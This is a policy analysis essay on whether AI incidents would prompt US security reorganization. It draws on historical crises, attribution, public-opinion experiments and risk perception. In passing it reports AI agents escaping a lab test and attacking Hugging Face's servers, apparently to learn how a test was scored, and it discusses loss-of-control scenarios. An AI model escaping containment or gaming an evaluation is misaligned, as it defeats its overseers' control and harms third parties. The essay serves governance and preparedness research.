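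*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the British policy institute Chatham House, similarly concludes from the financial crisis of 2007–08, COVID-19 and the WannaCry cyberattack that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms "but rarely create them from scratch." WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in a day in May 2017, disrupted over a third of England's health service trusts. Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, and the government then centralized its handling of cyber crises.

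The financial crisis is a partial counterexample. Twenty-two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the United States enacted a law that created a bureau to protect borrowers. But the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed such a body in 2007, so Congress did not have to invent it.

An existing institution may even make a new security body less likely, as CISA probably did after the Colonial Pipeline attack. An available solution and political alignment probably matter more for a reorganization, and by late 2026 Congress had plenty of solutions:

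- The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations.
- The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA to find the causes of major incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not regulate anyone or enforce rules.

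The investigations board would be a new permanent body, though a weak one. These bills lacked political alignment. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 could bring Congress to a consensus without any new incident, but they could not change the president's position.

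### What preparation means in practice

Chorev and Predd (2025), researchers at the policy research organization RAND, argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* for planning around crises instead of a single forecast. They begin with examples of events that overturned presidents' plans. George W. Bush wanted fewer commitments abroad before 9/11, and Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Russia before it invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but had not planned for the worst outcomes. Chorev and Predd want officials to work through hard choices about AI in advance and to consider ideas that seem infeasible today.

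Exercises are one way to do this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the National Security Council's most senior committee and recommended a response to an AI crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) proposes steps to take before a crisis, such as better protection of model weights.

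Some proposals call for preparation without reorganization. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers recommended that the government write contingency plans, hold regular exercises with companies and review incidents afterwards. They fear that panic after a disaster would set back American AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power, and they expect well-practised responders to prevent that panic. If they are right, good preparation would make drastic change less likely. The Super Intelligence Force's charter also gives it a limited task, which is to recommend stronger federal responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

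It is harder to decide what to prepare. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm, which works poorly when experts disagree widely about what AI will do. Britain's risk register put an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start instead from what a government would need to be able to do. Their method has five steps:

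1. They choose four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack.
2. For each threat they pick three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They look for a scenario to fit each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of answers, so that the collection is varied rather than merely likely.
3. They list 65 capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system.
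4. For each capability in each scenario, they judge whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness (E) and its harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3.
5. They apply a decision rule. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability scores a point for every scenario in which it is relevant, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2.

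So far they have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities. They judged that a government would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance, including the ability to verify developers' claims and to contain an AI system. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government would need 12 of the 13 at once, so lacking just one could make the whole response fail. They put the gap between what the scenarios require and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks.

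Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules because both help in many scenarios. But coordination seldom ends a crisis. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off a deployed system.

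These figures are only illustrative. The research team rated each capability itself, at most twice, and had to guess about actions no government has taken. The method also assumes a generic competent government, so it doesn't show what the United States in particular lacks. Still, the pattern agrees with the earlier cases. Existing American cyber agencies handled SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, while no agency clearly has the job of stopping an escaped AI system. If new institutions appear where old ones cannot improvise, a loss-of-control incident is more likely to lead to a new institution than a cyberattack of similar size.

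Preparation can also focus too much on the last shock. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the United States adopted for national emergency planning in the 2000s involved terrorism.

### Whether leaders need a disaster

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think no disaster is needed to make governments act. They consider most historical comparisons misleading, because oil spills and nuclear accidents rarely endangered politicians themselves, so politicians could wait to act. An AI system that permanently escaped control could kill politicians along with everyone else, and there might be no smaller accident first. People with this view argue that leaders will treat AI as seriously as a possible war once they understand this, so advocates should explain the danger now instead of hoping for a catastrophe that proves them right.

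Critics reply that emotion and vivid experience change most people's minds, while history does so less often and abstract forecasts hardly at all. This seems broadly right about the public, but the experience may not have to be real. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened 12 days before the Three Mile Island accident and helped make people afraid of it. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* are intended to do something similar for AI.

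Governments have sometimes created institutions without a disaster. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which mainly showed how capable AI had become. Few AI events have come closer than ChatGPT's release to causing a rapid reorganization, but ministers created the institute without legislation, to research and test AI rather than regulate companies.

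The US Space Force is better evidence. Congress created this new branch of the armed forces in December 2019, although nobody had attacked American satellites. The House had approved a similar plan in 2017, and President Trump took up the idea the following year. The Space Force shows that a determined president and an existing proposal can be enough, though it is not a rapid reorganization in the sense used here, because there is no triggering event from which to measure its speed. Trump said he would model his AI force on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026), but no law establishes the AI force.

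In 2026, one warning seemed to influence legislators without a disaster. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI would get out of control. However, he resigned after a summer of incidents that made his fears easier to believe, and no such bill appears to have become law by early December.

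Leaders who are convinced of the danger may not respond as advocates expect. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." A president could believe that AI threatens his own life and still conclude that the United States must build it before China does.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

A third possibility is that governments gradually recognize AI's importance as it becomes more capable, more profitable and more useful to the military. The best-known forecast of this kind is "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected officials to reach a consensus "slowly at first, then all at once" and then put the national security agencies in charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.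 He did not think the government would need to own the laboratories, which might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

| Forecast | Expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI earns big technology companies more than $100 billion a year | About 2025–26 | Correct, if Nvidia's sales of chips for data centres count |
| Models outperform people with PhDs at solving problems | About 2025–26 | Largely correct on tests |
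| The mood in Washington becomes sombre | About 2026–27 | Partly correct |
| A government project is under way | Between late 2026 and 2028 | No public sign of it, but not yet due |

His technical forecasts have held up fairly well. Egan and colleagues report that scores on one set of PhD-level science questions rose from 36% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 85% for GPT-5 in 2025, and a model had already overtaken human experts in 2024. But multiple-choice questions are a narrow measure of the general problem-solving he was forecasting.

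The political forecast is harder to judge. *Khaleej Times* reports that attitudes to AI in Washington have soured, but largely because voters fear for their jobs and society. In one midterm exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring, and voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Such pressure is more likely to lead to rules on electricity and employment than to a secret national laboratory.

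Aschenbrenner expected officials to ask in 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AI, but the US-China commission had already endorsed the idea in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on a year of research into how such a project could work, describes growing calls for deeper government involvement. Yet in September 2026 the administration chose a voluntary accord that left the companies in charge. So far officials have become more worried about AI but have not taken it over.

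Aschenbrenner supported his forecast with two historical comparisons, one of which was the American response to COVID-19. In early 2020 many American leaders dismissed the virus, but within weeks much of the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. This supports his claim about speed, but the spending did little to change institutions.

The atomic bomb is a closer comparison, and people who think no disaster is needed cite it too. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb in 1939. The government committee that followed gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and then ignored a British report of March 1941 that judged a bomb achievable. The full-scale American effort began only that December, but Roosevelt had approved a larger programme in October, before Pearl Harbor, so no single attack on the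 United States caused the expansion. The comparison with a gradual awakening in peacetime is weaker than it looks, though, because Germany had by then conquered much of Europe and the war kept producing new reasons for alarm.

Aschenbrenner still allowed that events could act as triggers. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI, and thought the discovery that China had infiltrated American laboratories was fairly likely to be a major factor. The closest event so far involved the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Lau and colleagues, its chief executive admitted in November 2026 to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Members of Congress pressed for investigations and tighter export controls on chips, which fell far short of a government project.

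### Warnings that people misread

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, doubt that events will persuade people. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue, like Bostrom, that a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy early attempt. Any disaster that people survived would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI laboratories might claim that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

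They also think people get used to warnings. In August 2025 they predicted that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news." The Hugging Face breach suggests otherwise, since it led to hearings, bills and pauses in training. But it did not bring a decisive response, at least in the months that followed, so they were right that an escape need not bring one.

Yudkowsky and Soares use historical examples of how governments respond to shocks. COVID-19 did not lead the world to ban the riskiest research on viruses, even though many scientists considered a laboratory leak possible. After 9/11, officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the attacks to justify a war against a largely unrelated country. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a small AI disaster might bring about a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one. The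 same logic would apply to a new cyber agency or a military AI project. An event that people misread can still cause a reorganization, but its form is decided by the people who already have a plan.

### Telling accumulation from a single cause

Small incidents could add up to what no single one achieves. A simple model shows when this might happen. Suppose one incident occurs every month and adds one unit of political pressure, and a share d of the previous month's pressure remains. After n months the pressure is

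P(n) = 1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d).

Suppose also that Congress creates a new body once the pressure reaches 5. If half the pressure fades each month (d = 0.5), it never exceeds 2, and Congress doesn't create the body however long the incidents continue. If only a tenth fades (d = 0.9), the pressure passes 5 in the seventh month.

Commentators would probably call the seventh incident the trigger, though it was no worse than the first. Without it, the next two incidents would have pushed the pressure past 5 only two months later, so the seventh would not count as a trigger. Real incidents vary in size and political pressure has no unit, but the model suggests that the right question about a supposed trigger is whether the next incident would have had the same effect.

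Several kinds of evidence could help show whether reorganization comes from accumulated concern or a single event. If concern accumulates, later incidents should bring stronger responses than earlier ones of about the same size. If people get used to incidents, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the responses should weaken. If a single event is the cause, stalled proposals should move little before it and advance soon after. The dates of drafts would also help, as would the reasons lawmakers gave before they knew which event would become famous.

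The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) ties that bill to one "unprecedented" event, but *Khaleej Times* reports that worries in Washington "gained force from a run of incidents". The incidents that became public in October and November drew no clearly stronger response than the July breach, but they were also smaller, so they don't show whether concern was building or fading.

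The decade before 9/11 is evidence against the idea that smaller events can add up to a reorganization on their own. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998 and the destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000, and agencies mostly ignored the reforms that official studies kept recommending. Early in 2001 a national commission proposed a homeland security agency, and in March a congressman introduced a bill to create one. The bill made no progress until September. Years of smaller attacks had helped produce the plan for a new department, but it took a much larger attack to get the plan through Congress.

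## Must a foreign adversary be to blame?

The attack that finally got the homeland security plan through Congress came from a foreign enemy, and most of the other famous triggers also had a foreign adversary to blame. One possible explanation is that security institutions reorganize only against enemies. Armies and spy agencies exist to deal with opponents who hide their plans and adapt, which accidents don't do. An enemy also makes it easier to treat an issue as a threat to national survival that justifies exceptional measures, which political scientists call securitization. On this view, regulators and courts would handle an AI accident, as they did the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. After the spill, the Interior Department broke up the agency that had overseen offshore drilling, while the security agencies carried on much as before.

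The best evidence that a foreign adversary isn't necessary is Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than a thousand people in August 2005. Thirteen months later Congress moved most of the Department of Homeland Security's preparedness work back into FEMA and barred the department from taking FEMA's functions away again. This was a lasting transfer of powers inside a security department, and it followed a disaster caused by a storm and worsened by officials who handled it badly. Someone who thinks an enemy is necessary can reply that FEMA is a relief agency and that the change didn't affect the military or intelligence agencies. That is fair, but anyone who makes this reply accepts that a reorganization can happen without an enemy and disputes only which institutions can change that way.

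An older hacking case is stronger evidence that a foreign government need not be to blame. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders got into Pentagon computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Within about four weeks, the FBI had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California, whom a young Israeli had coached. That December, months after officials learned that no government was behind the intrusions, the Pentagon set up a joint network-defense task force, an ancestor of today's Cyber Command. The teenagers may only have sped this up, because an NSA team had broken into the same networks in an exercise the year before.

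### How a government decides whom to blame

Attribution takes at least four steps, and an error in an early step can carry through to the later ones.

1. Investigators collect technical evidence, such as malicious code, server addresses and the hours the attackers keep. Attackers can forge it. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics planted traces of a North Korean group in their software, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers. AI agents make this evidence less informative, because they can imitate anyone's code and can work at any hour.
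2. Intelligence agencies add secret sources and reach a judgement with low, moderate or high confidence. The level describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Analysts lean heavily on a rival's known aims and on conversations they intercept. When an agent acts without instructions, there are no conspirators to overhear, and its aims may look senseless. Few analysts would have guessed that the agents in the Hugging Face breach wanted to learn how a test was scored.
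3. Political leaders decide whether to name the culprit. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, warn that China and the United States understand public attribution differently and that this is harming relations. AI adds the problem of whom to name, since the developer, the operator and the owner of the servers may be in three countries. Finding a Chinese open-weight model in an attack would prove little, because anyone can download one.
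4. The public accepts the accusation or doesn't. Schulzke, in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, argues that researchers have treated attribution as a technical problem for security professionals and politicians and neglected how uncertainty hinders the public's understanding. An official who blamed an AI system that nobody had directed would be asking people to accept an unfamiliar kind of culprit.

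A denial does not necessarily undo the third step. Governments often deny attacks that everyone is fairly sure they carried out. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that such attacks make retaliation more likely but milder.

The new kind of culprit also matters at the second step, because analysts may leave it off their list. Suppose, in an invented example, that they start with a 50% chance that a Chinese agency carried out an attack, a 40% chance that criminals did, and a 10% chance that a company's test escaped. They then learn that the attackers did something strange, which would happen in half of escaped tests but only a tenth of deliberate attacks. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching share gives 5%, 4% and 5%. Dividing each result by their total makes China and an escaped test equally likely, at about 36% each. Analysts who had never considered an escaped test would put China at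 56%. A government that had spent years watching for Chinese hackers could easily make this error.

### Experiments on blame and retaliation

Several research teams have described invented attacks to the public and asked how their government should respond. In most of these experiments, deaths affect people's answers more than anything about the attacker. Kreps and Das (2017), in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, recruited 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and told them about a Russian cyberattack. In some versions it drained bank accounts, and in others it caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants and killed hundreds or thousands of Americans. Deaths raised support for airstrikes on Russia by about 32 percentage points. Radiation may explain part of that increase, since every deadly version involved a nuclear accident.

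The same experiment varied how the government assigned blame. When both parties backed the intelligence assessment, support rose by about 6 points each for airstrikes, sanctions and a similar cyberattack in return. Describing Russia as "almost certainly" rather than "probably" involved made no appreciable difference. Kreps and Das suspect that people could not tell the two phrases apart.

The type of attack seems to matter too. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider showed almost 1,100 Americans one of nine versions of an attack on a power plant. Each version combined one of three means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with one of three effects (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout) (Schneider 2018, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*). They reported in Good Authority that, where thousands died, 42% supported airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55% after a conventional attack and 62%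 after a nuclear one. If the nine groups were about equal, each had roughly 120 people, and the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is only about twice its standard error, which makes it less convincing than the 20-point gap between cyber and nuclear attacks.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, found that support for retaliation differed less between cyber and conventional attacks when the attacks killed people. In their main experiment, 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel were randomly assigned to watch either no video or one of four realistic television reports about an attack on a railway. The attack, carried out by cyber or conventional means, either derailed a train, killing seven passengers, or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. People then rated their support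 for military and cyber strikes from 1 to 6. Support was about 0.4 points lower after the cyber theft than after the deadly conventional attack. After the deadly cyberattack, it was only about 0.15 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence about Americans. Most of the effect came from British and Israeli participants, and none of the differences among the 607 Americans was statistically significant. People who saw no video also supported retaliation about as much as those who saw the deadly attacks, apparently because they imagined something terrible. The experiment does show that people will support retaliation before they know who attacked, since the cyberattacker in the videos was "as-yet-unidentified".

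*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) is the most useful study on the effect of a named culprit. It varied several features of an attack at once. Americans wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers, but they judged domestic and international attacks in broadly similar ways. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory* quotes Leal and Musgrave as finding pressure for harsher responses to severe attacks "especially if the aggressor is a US citizen", which counts against the idea that only foreigners make people demand strong action.

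Uncertainty about the culprit generally lowers support for retaliation, but the size of the effect depends on which country is suspected. In a choice experiment with 2,025 Americans, reported in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) found that respondents gave diplomatic allies the benefit of the doubt more often than rivals. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Shandler gives the example that a 50% chance that China was responsible brings more support for retaliation than a 50% chance that England was.

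Unlike most of this work, Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to uncertainty* (2023) found that the certainty and timing of attribution mattered most and that the scale of the attack made no difference. The reason for the disagreement isn't clear. The Russian experiment might have found no effect of certainty only because it used two similar phrases, but the conflict over scale is harder to dismiss.

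All these experiments measure support for retaliation, which is a poor substitute for support for reorganization. Retaliation requires somebody to retaliate against, so using this measure makes it more likely that blame will appear to matter. Congress can reorganize an agency without an adversary to blame, for example after a hurricane. *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies*, by Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues, instead examines how cyberattacks affect support for surveillance, which is closer to giving an agency new powers. The retaliation experiments also involved deliberate attacks, so they provide little evidence of how people would react to an AI system that nobody had told to attack.

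### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The letters praised Allah and carried the date of the September 11 attacks. President Bush said in mid-October that there might be a link to Osama bin Laden, and some news reports suggested a link to Iraq.

The government responded by raising annual spending on civilian biodefence from well under $1 billion to several billion within two years. In June 2002, less than nine months after the first letters, Congress passed a law that tightened the rules for laboratories handling dangerous germs. The law also created an office for public health emergencies in the health department, and that office's successor still exists. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set aside $5.6 billion for vaccines and drugs.

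The FBI eventually suspected Bruce Ivins, an American microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges. The bureau had previously spent years investigating another American scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The case against Ivins did not convince everyone, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

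The timing suggests that early suspicion of foreigners did not drive the programmes. In November 2001 the FBI published a profile that leaned towards a domestic culprit, a man working alone with access to a laboratory. Congress passed the 2002 law seven months later. By then its members had a reason to act regardless of who had sent the letters, since any other enemy could try the same thing. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the United Nations of the letters while making the case against Iraq.

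The effects of the anthrax letters are harder to separate from those of 9/11, which happened a week before the first letters were posted. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 is a clearer case, because no foreign attack happened around the same time. It killed 168 people, and many commentators at first suspected terrorists from the Middle East, but police soon had an American, Timothy McVeigh, in custody. Six months later, President Clinton created a committee, which still exists, to set security standards for federal buildings. A year after the bombing, Congress passed a counterterrorism law that included an official list of foreign terrorist organizations. A domestic attack can evidently lead to new powers and a small permanent body, but these changes were far smaller than those of 2001 and 2002.

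The anthrax letters also show how a mistaken belief about the culprit can distort the response. If Ivins was responsible, the danger came from someone with authorized access to anthrax. The expansion of biodefence research gave many more people that access, although new laboratory rules offset some of the risk.

### If China had been blamed in July 2026

For five days in July, the public knew that an AI agent system had attacked Hugging Face but not that the system was OpenAI's. Hendrix reports that Hugging Face had described the attack as the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, which would have made most readers think of hackers rather than a laboratory test. China was an obvious suspect because Anthropic had blamed a Chinese state group for the GTG-1002 campaign eight months earlier, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 happened to come out on the day of Hugging Face's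 announcement.

No American official appears to have accused China during those five days. A formal accusation that quickly would have been unusual, since France took about a month to blame Iran for the attack on its supermarkets. But a senator or cabinet secretary could have accused China on television without waiting for the intelligence agencies. The public might well have believed them, since Americans give rivals little benefit of the doubt.

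A government can do damage in five days, even though that is too little time to build an institution. On 4 August 1964, American sailors reported a North Vietnamese attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. A real attack had occurred two days earlier, but this one almost certainly never took place. Congress authorized the use of force on 7 August, with only two senators opposed. Historians established the error long after the war had ended.

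A careful president would want stronger evidence against China than the public does. If p is the probability that China is responsible, B the benefit of accusing it correctly and C the harm of accusing it wrongly, an accusation is worthwhile only if pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C). If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as a true one would do good, the president should be more than 80% sure. A false accusation does the most harm when the accused rival can retaliate, as China can, and China is also the country Americans are quickest to suspect.

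In July the truth came out quickly because OpenAI, which alone held the decisive records, investigated its own systems and told the public what it found. If the president had already accused China, OpenAI would have found it much more awkward to contradict him, though some staff would probably have leaked the truth. If the mistake had lasted for months, the NSA and Cyber Command would have been the natural agencies to strengthen, and Congress would probably have turned to restrictions on Chinese models. Neither response would have made OpenAI isolate its next test properly. A new programme might also have continued after the mistake was corrected, as the biodefence programmes continued after the suspicion of al-Qaeda and Iraq ended.

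### What blame decides

| Event | Foreign adversary blamed | What changed | Time from event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon intrusions, February 1998 | Only at first | A military task force to defend Pentagon networks | 10 months |
| 9/11, 2001 | Yes | The Department of Homeland Security | 14 months |
| Anthrax letters, from September 2001 | Suspected at first | A preparedness office in the health department and stricter laboratory rules | Under 9 months |
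| Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | No | FEMA regained powers by law | 13 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | No | New offshore drilling regulators replaced the old agency | 17 months |

The claim that a foreign adversary must be to blame seems false. Hurricane Katrina is a counterexample if FEMA counts as a security body, and the Pentagon intrusions are another if the teenagers made a real difference. The slow response to COVID-19 is only weak evidence for the claim.

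The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that blame mainly affects which institutions act. The two events with no suspected enemy led to changes at a relief agency and a regulator, while the military or the new homeland security department gained after the others. Even this is uncertain, because we would expect much the same results if the kind of damage determined which institutions act. FEMA handles hurricanes and the Pentagon handles intrusions into its own networks, whoever is at fault. After an anthrax attack in which terrorists were suspected, the health department still got much of the money.

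An AI event could distinguish between the two explanations, since the same agent could cause the same blackout on a foreign government's orders or during an American company's test. If blame determines which agencies gain most, those would be the NSA and Cyber Command after the first blackout, and the Commerce or Energy Department after the second. A foreign culprit might even make anyone less likely to deal with AI, because people would be angry at the country rather than the technology.

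Researchers could test part of this cheaply with a survey. They could describe the same deadly blackout to every respondent, vary only whether a Chinese agency, a criminal group or an American company's escaped AI agent caused it, and ask which body should get new powers. Congress might not follow public opinion, so a more decisive test would be a real disaster, with dozens of deaths, caused by an American AI system and with no foreign suspect at any stage. If Congress gave the NSA lasting new authority or created a new security body within two years, that would show that even the institutions that usually fight foreign enemies can be reorganized without a foreign adversary to blame. If Congress only strengthened a regulator, that would be weaker evidence that a foreign adversary is necessary. The evidence would be stronger if a foreign attack that did similar harm at about the same time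 had led to a new security body.

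## Must the public be afraid?

Fear might explain the famous triggers better than foreign blame does. Pearl Harbor, Korea and 9/11 all frightened Americans, and in most experiments on retaliation, deaths changed people's answers more than the attacker's identity did. On this view, frightened voters demand protection, and legislators provide it to keep their seats. The political effect of an AI event would then depend on how much it frightens people, which can differ greatly from how much damage it does.

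### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why some hazards worry people more than others. For a 1978 study led by Baruch Fischhoff, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies on nine seven-point scales. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

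Many of the scales rose and fell together, so two underlying factors could account for most of the differences between hazards. If r is the average rating of hazard h on scale c, measured from the average for all hazards, then roughly

r(h, c) ≈ a(c) × D(h) + b(c) × U(h).

Here D is the hazard's dread, U is its unfamiliarity, and a and b are how strongly the scale reflects each. Hazards score high on dread when they feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, and high on unfamiliarity when they are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while a group of experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths fairly closely, ranked it 20th.

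Slovic later argued that people treat some accidents as signals. A train wreck can kill many passengers without changing what people believe about trains. But a small accident in a system that few people understand, such as a nuclear reactor, can make the public expect worse ones, as Three Mile Island did.

The two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, have held up reasonably well. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) asked 382 people about 24 hazards, including nine modern concerns such as fake news. The same two factors appeared in the averaged answers, but individuals' answers gave them only modest support. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that ratings of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines did not always divide into these factors, so the pattern may not fit every new hazard.

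Nobody appears to have published ratings of AI on both factors. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* comes close, because it examines how dread might widen political differences over the use of AI in high-stakes tasks. Unfamiliarity also seems to matter. In a survey experiment with 1,800 people, *Between AI fear and digital agency* found that participants who knew little about generative AI were more afraid of its influence on knowledge. Showing participants political content made with AI made them more sensitive to the risks, especially the less knowledgeable.

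An AI system escaping control would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, since even its developers might not understand what it was doing. A biological attack would be dreadful but more familiar. The theft of model weights would be unfamiliar but not very dreadful, at least until somebody used them. These ratings could change as people get used to AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that people tend to see useful technologies as safer. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the value people place on AI depends on the risks and benefits they perceive, but not on how likely they think a development is.

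### How fear can outgrow the damage

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why some minor accidents have large effects. News of an event passes through "amplification stations" such as scientists, journalists, campaigners and public agencies, each of which selects information, interprets it and passes it on. People then respond, for example by protesting or refusing to buy a product, and their responses can do more economic and political damage than the accident did. The same process can also reduce concern about a risk, as happened with radon gas in homes. Distrust is one factor that can increase concern. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman, Miller and colleagues gave people invented news stories, and readers perceived a greater risk when the story described a public meeting full of distrust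 and controversy. But the 1988 paper offers a framework rather than a finished theory, and it does not predict whether the public reaction to an AI incident will be large or small, because it can accommodate either.

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that fear can also exceed the danger because people pay little attention to how unlikely a risk is when it stirs strong emotions. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes an experiment in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein argues that terrorists exploit this tendency and that the law often responds to it. If AI frightened people as much as terrorism does, a single incident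 might lead them to demand action even if it convinced no one that a catastrophe was likely. The $20 result suggests that this would not happen if people found the danger believable but felt little about it.

### Images and named victims

People often respond more to one person's story than to statistics about many people. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, participants who had earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Participants who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have weakened the effect of the girl's story.

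Something similar may have happened with AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that public searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press covered AI-related suicides that month. Earlier warnings that AI could cause human extinction had no comparable effect on searches. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while extinction did worst in every demographic group.

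Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public on AI, and searches measure curiosity rather than support for a policy. Still, the political response suggests that a named victim can draw politicians' attention. Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In October, California enacted a consumer protection law on companion chatbots, which a state senator had introduced in January, before Raine died. The law was not a national security measure, so an identifiable victim may affect what kind of institution acts, as well as whether any does.

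The Hugging Face breach produced no images and no victim whom most people could picture. Software agents had attacked a company's servers, and the main evidence was text on a message board. People could more easily picture a hospital whose equipment failed during such an attack, particularly if a patient died and the family spoke to reporters.

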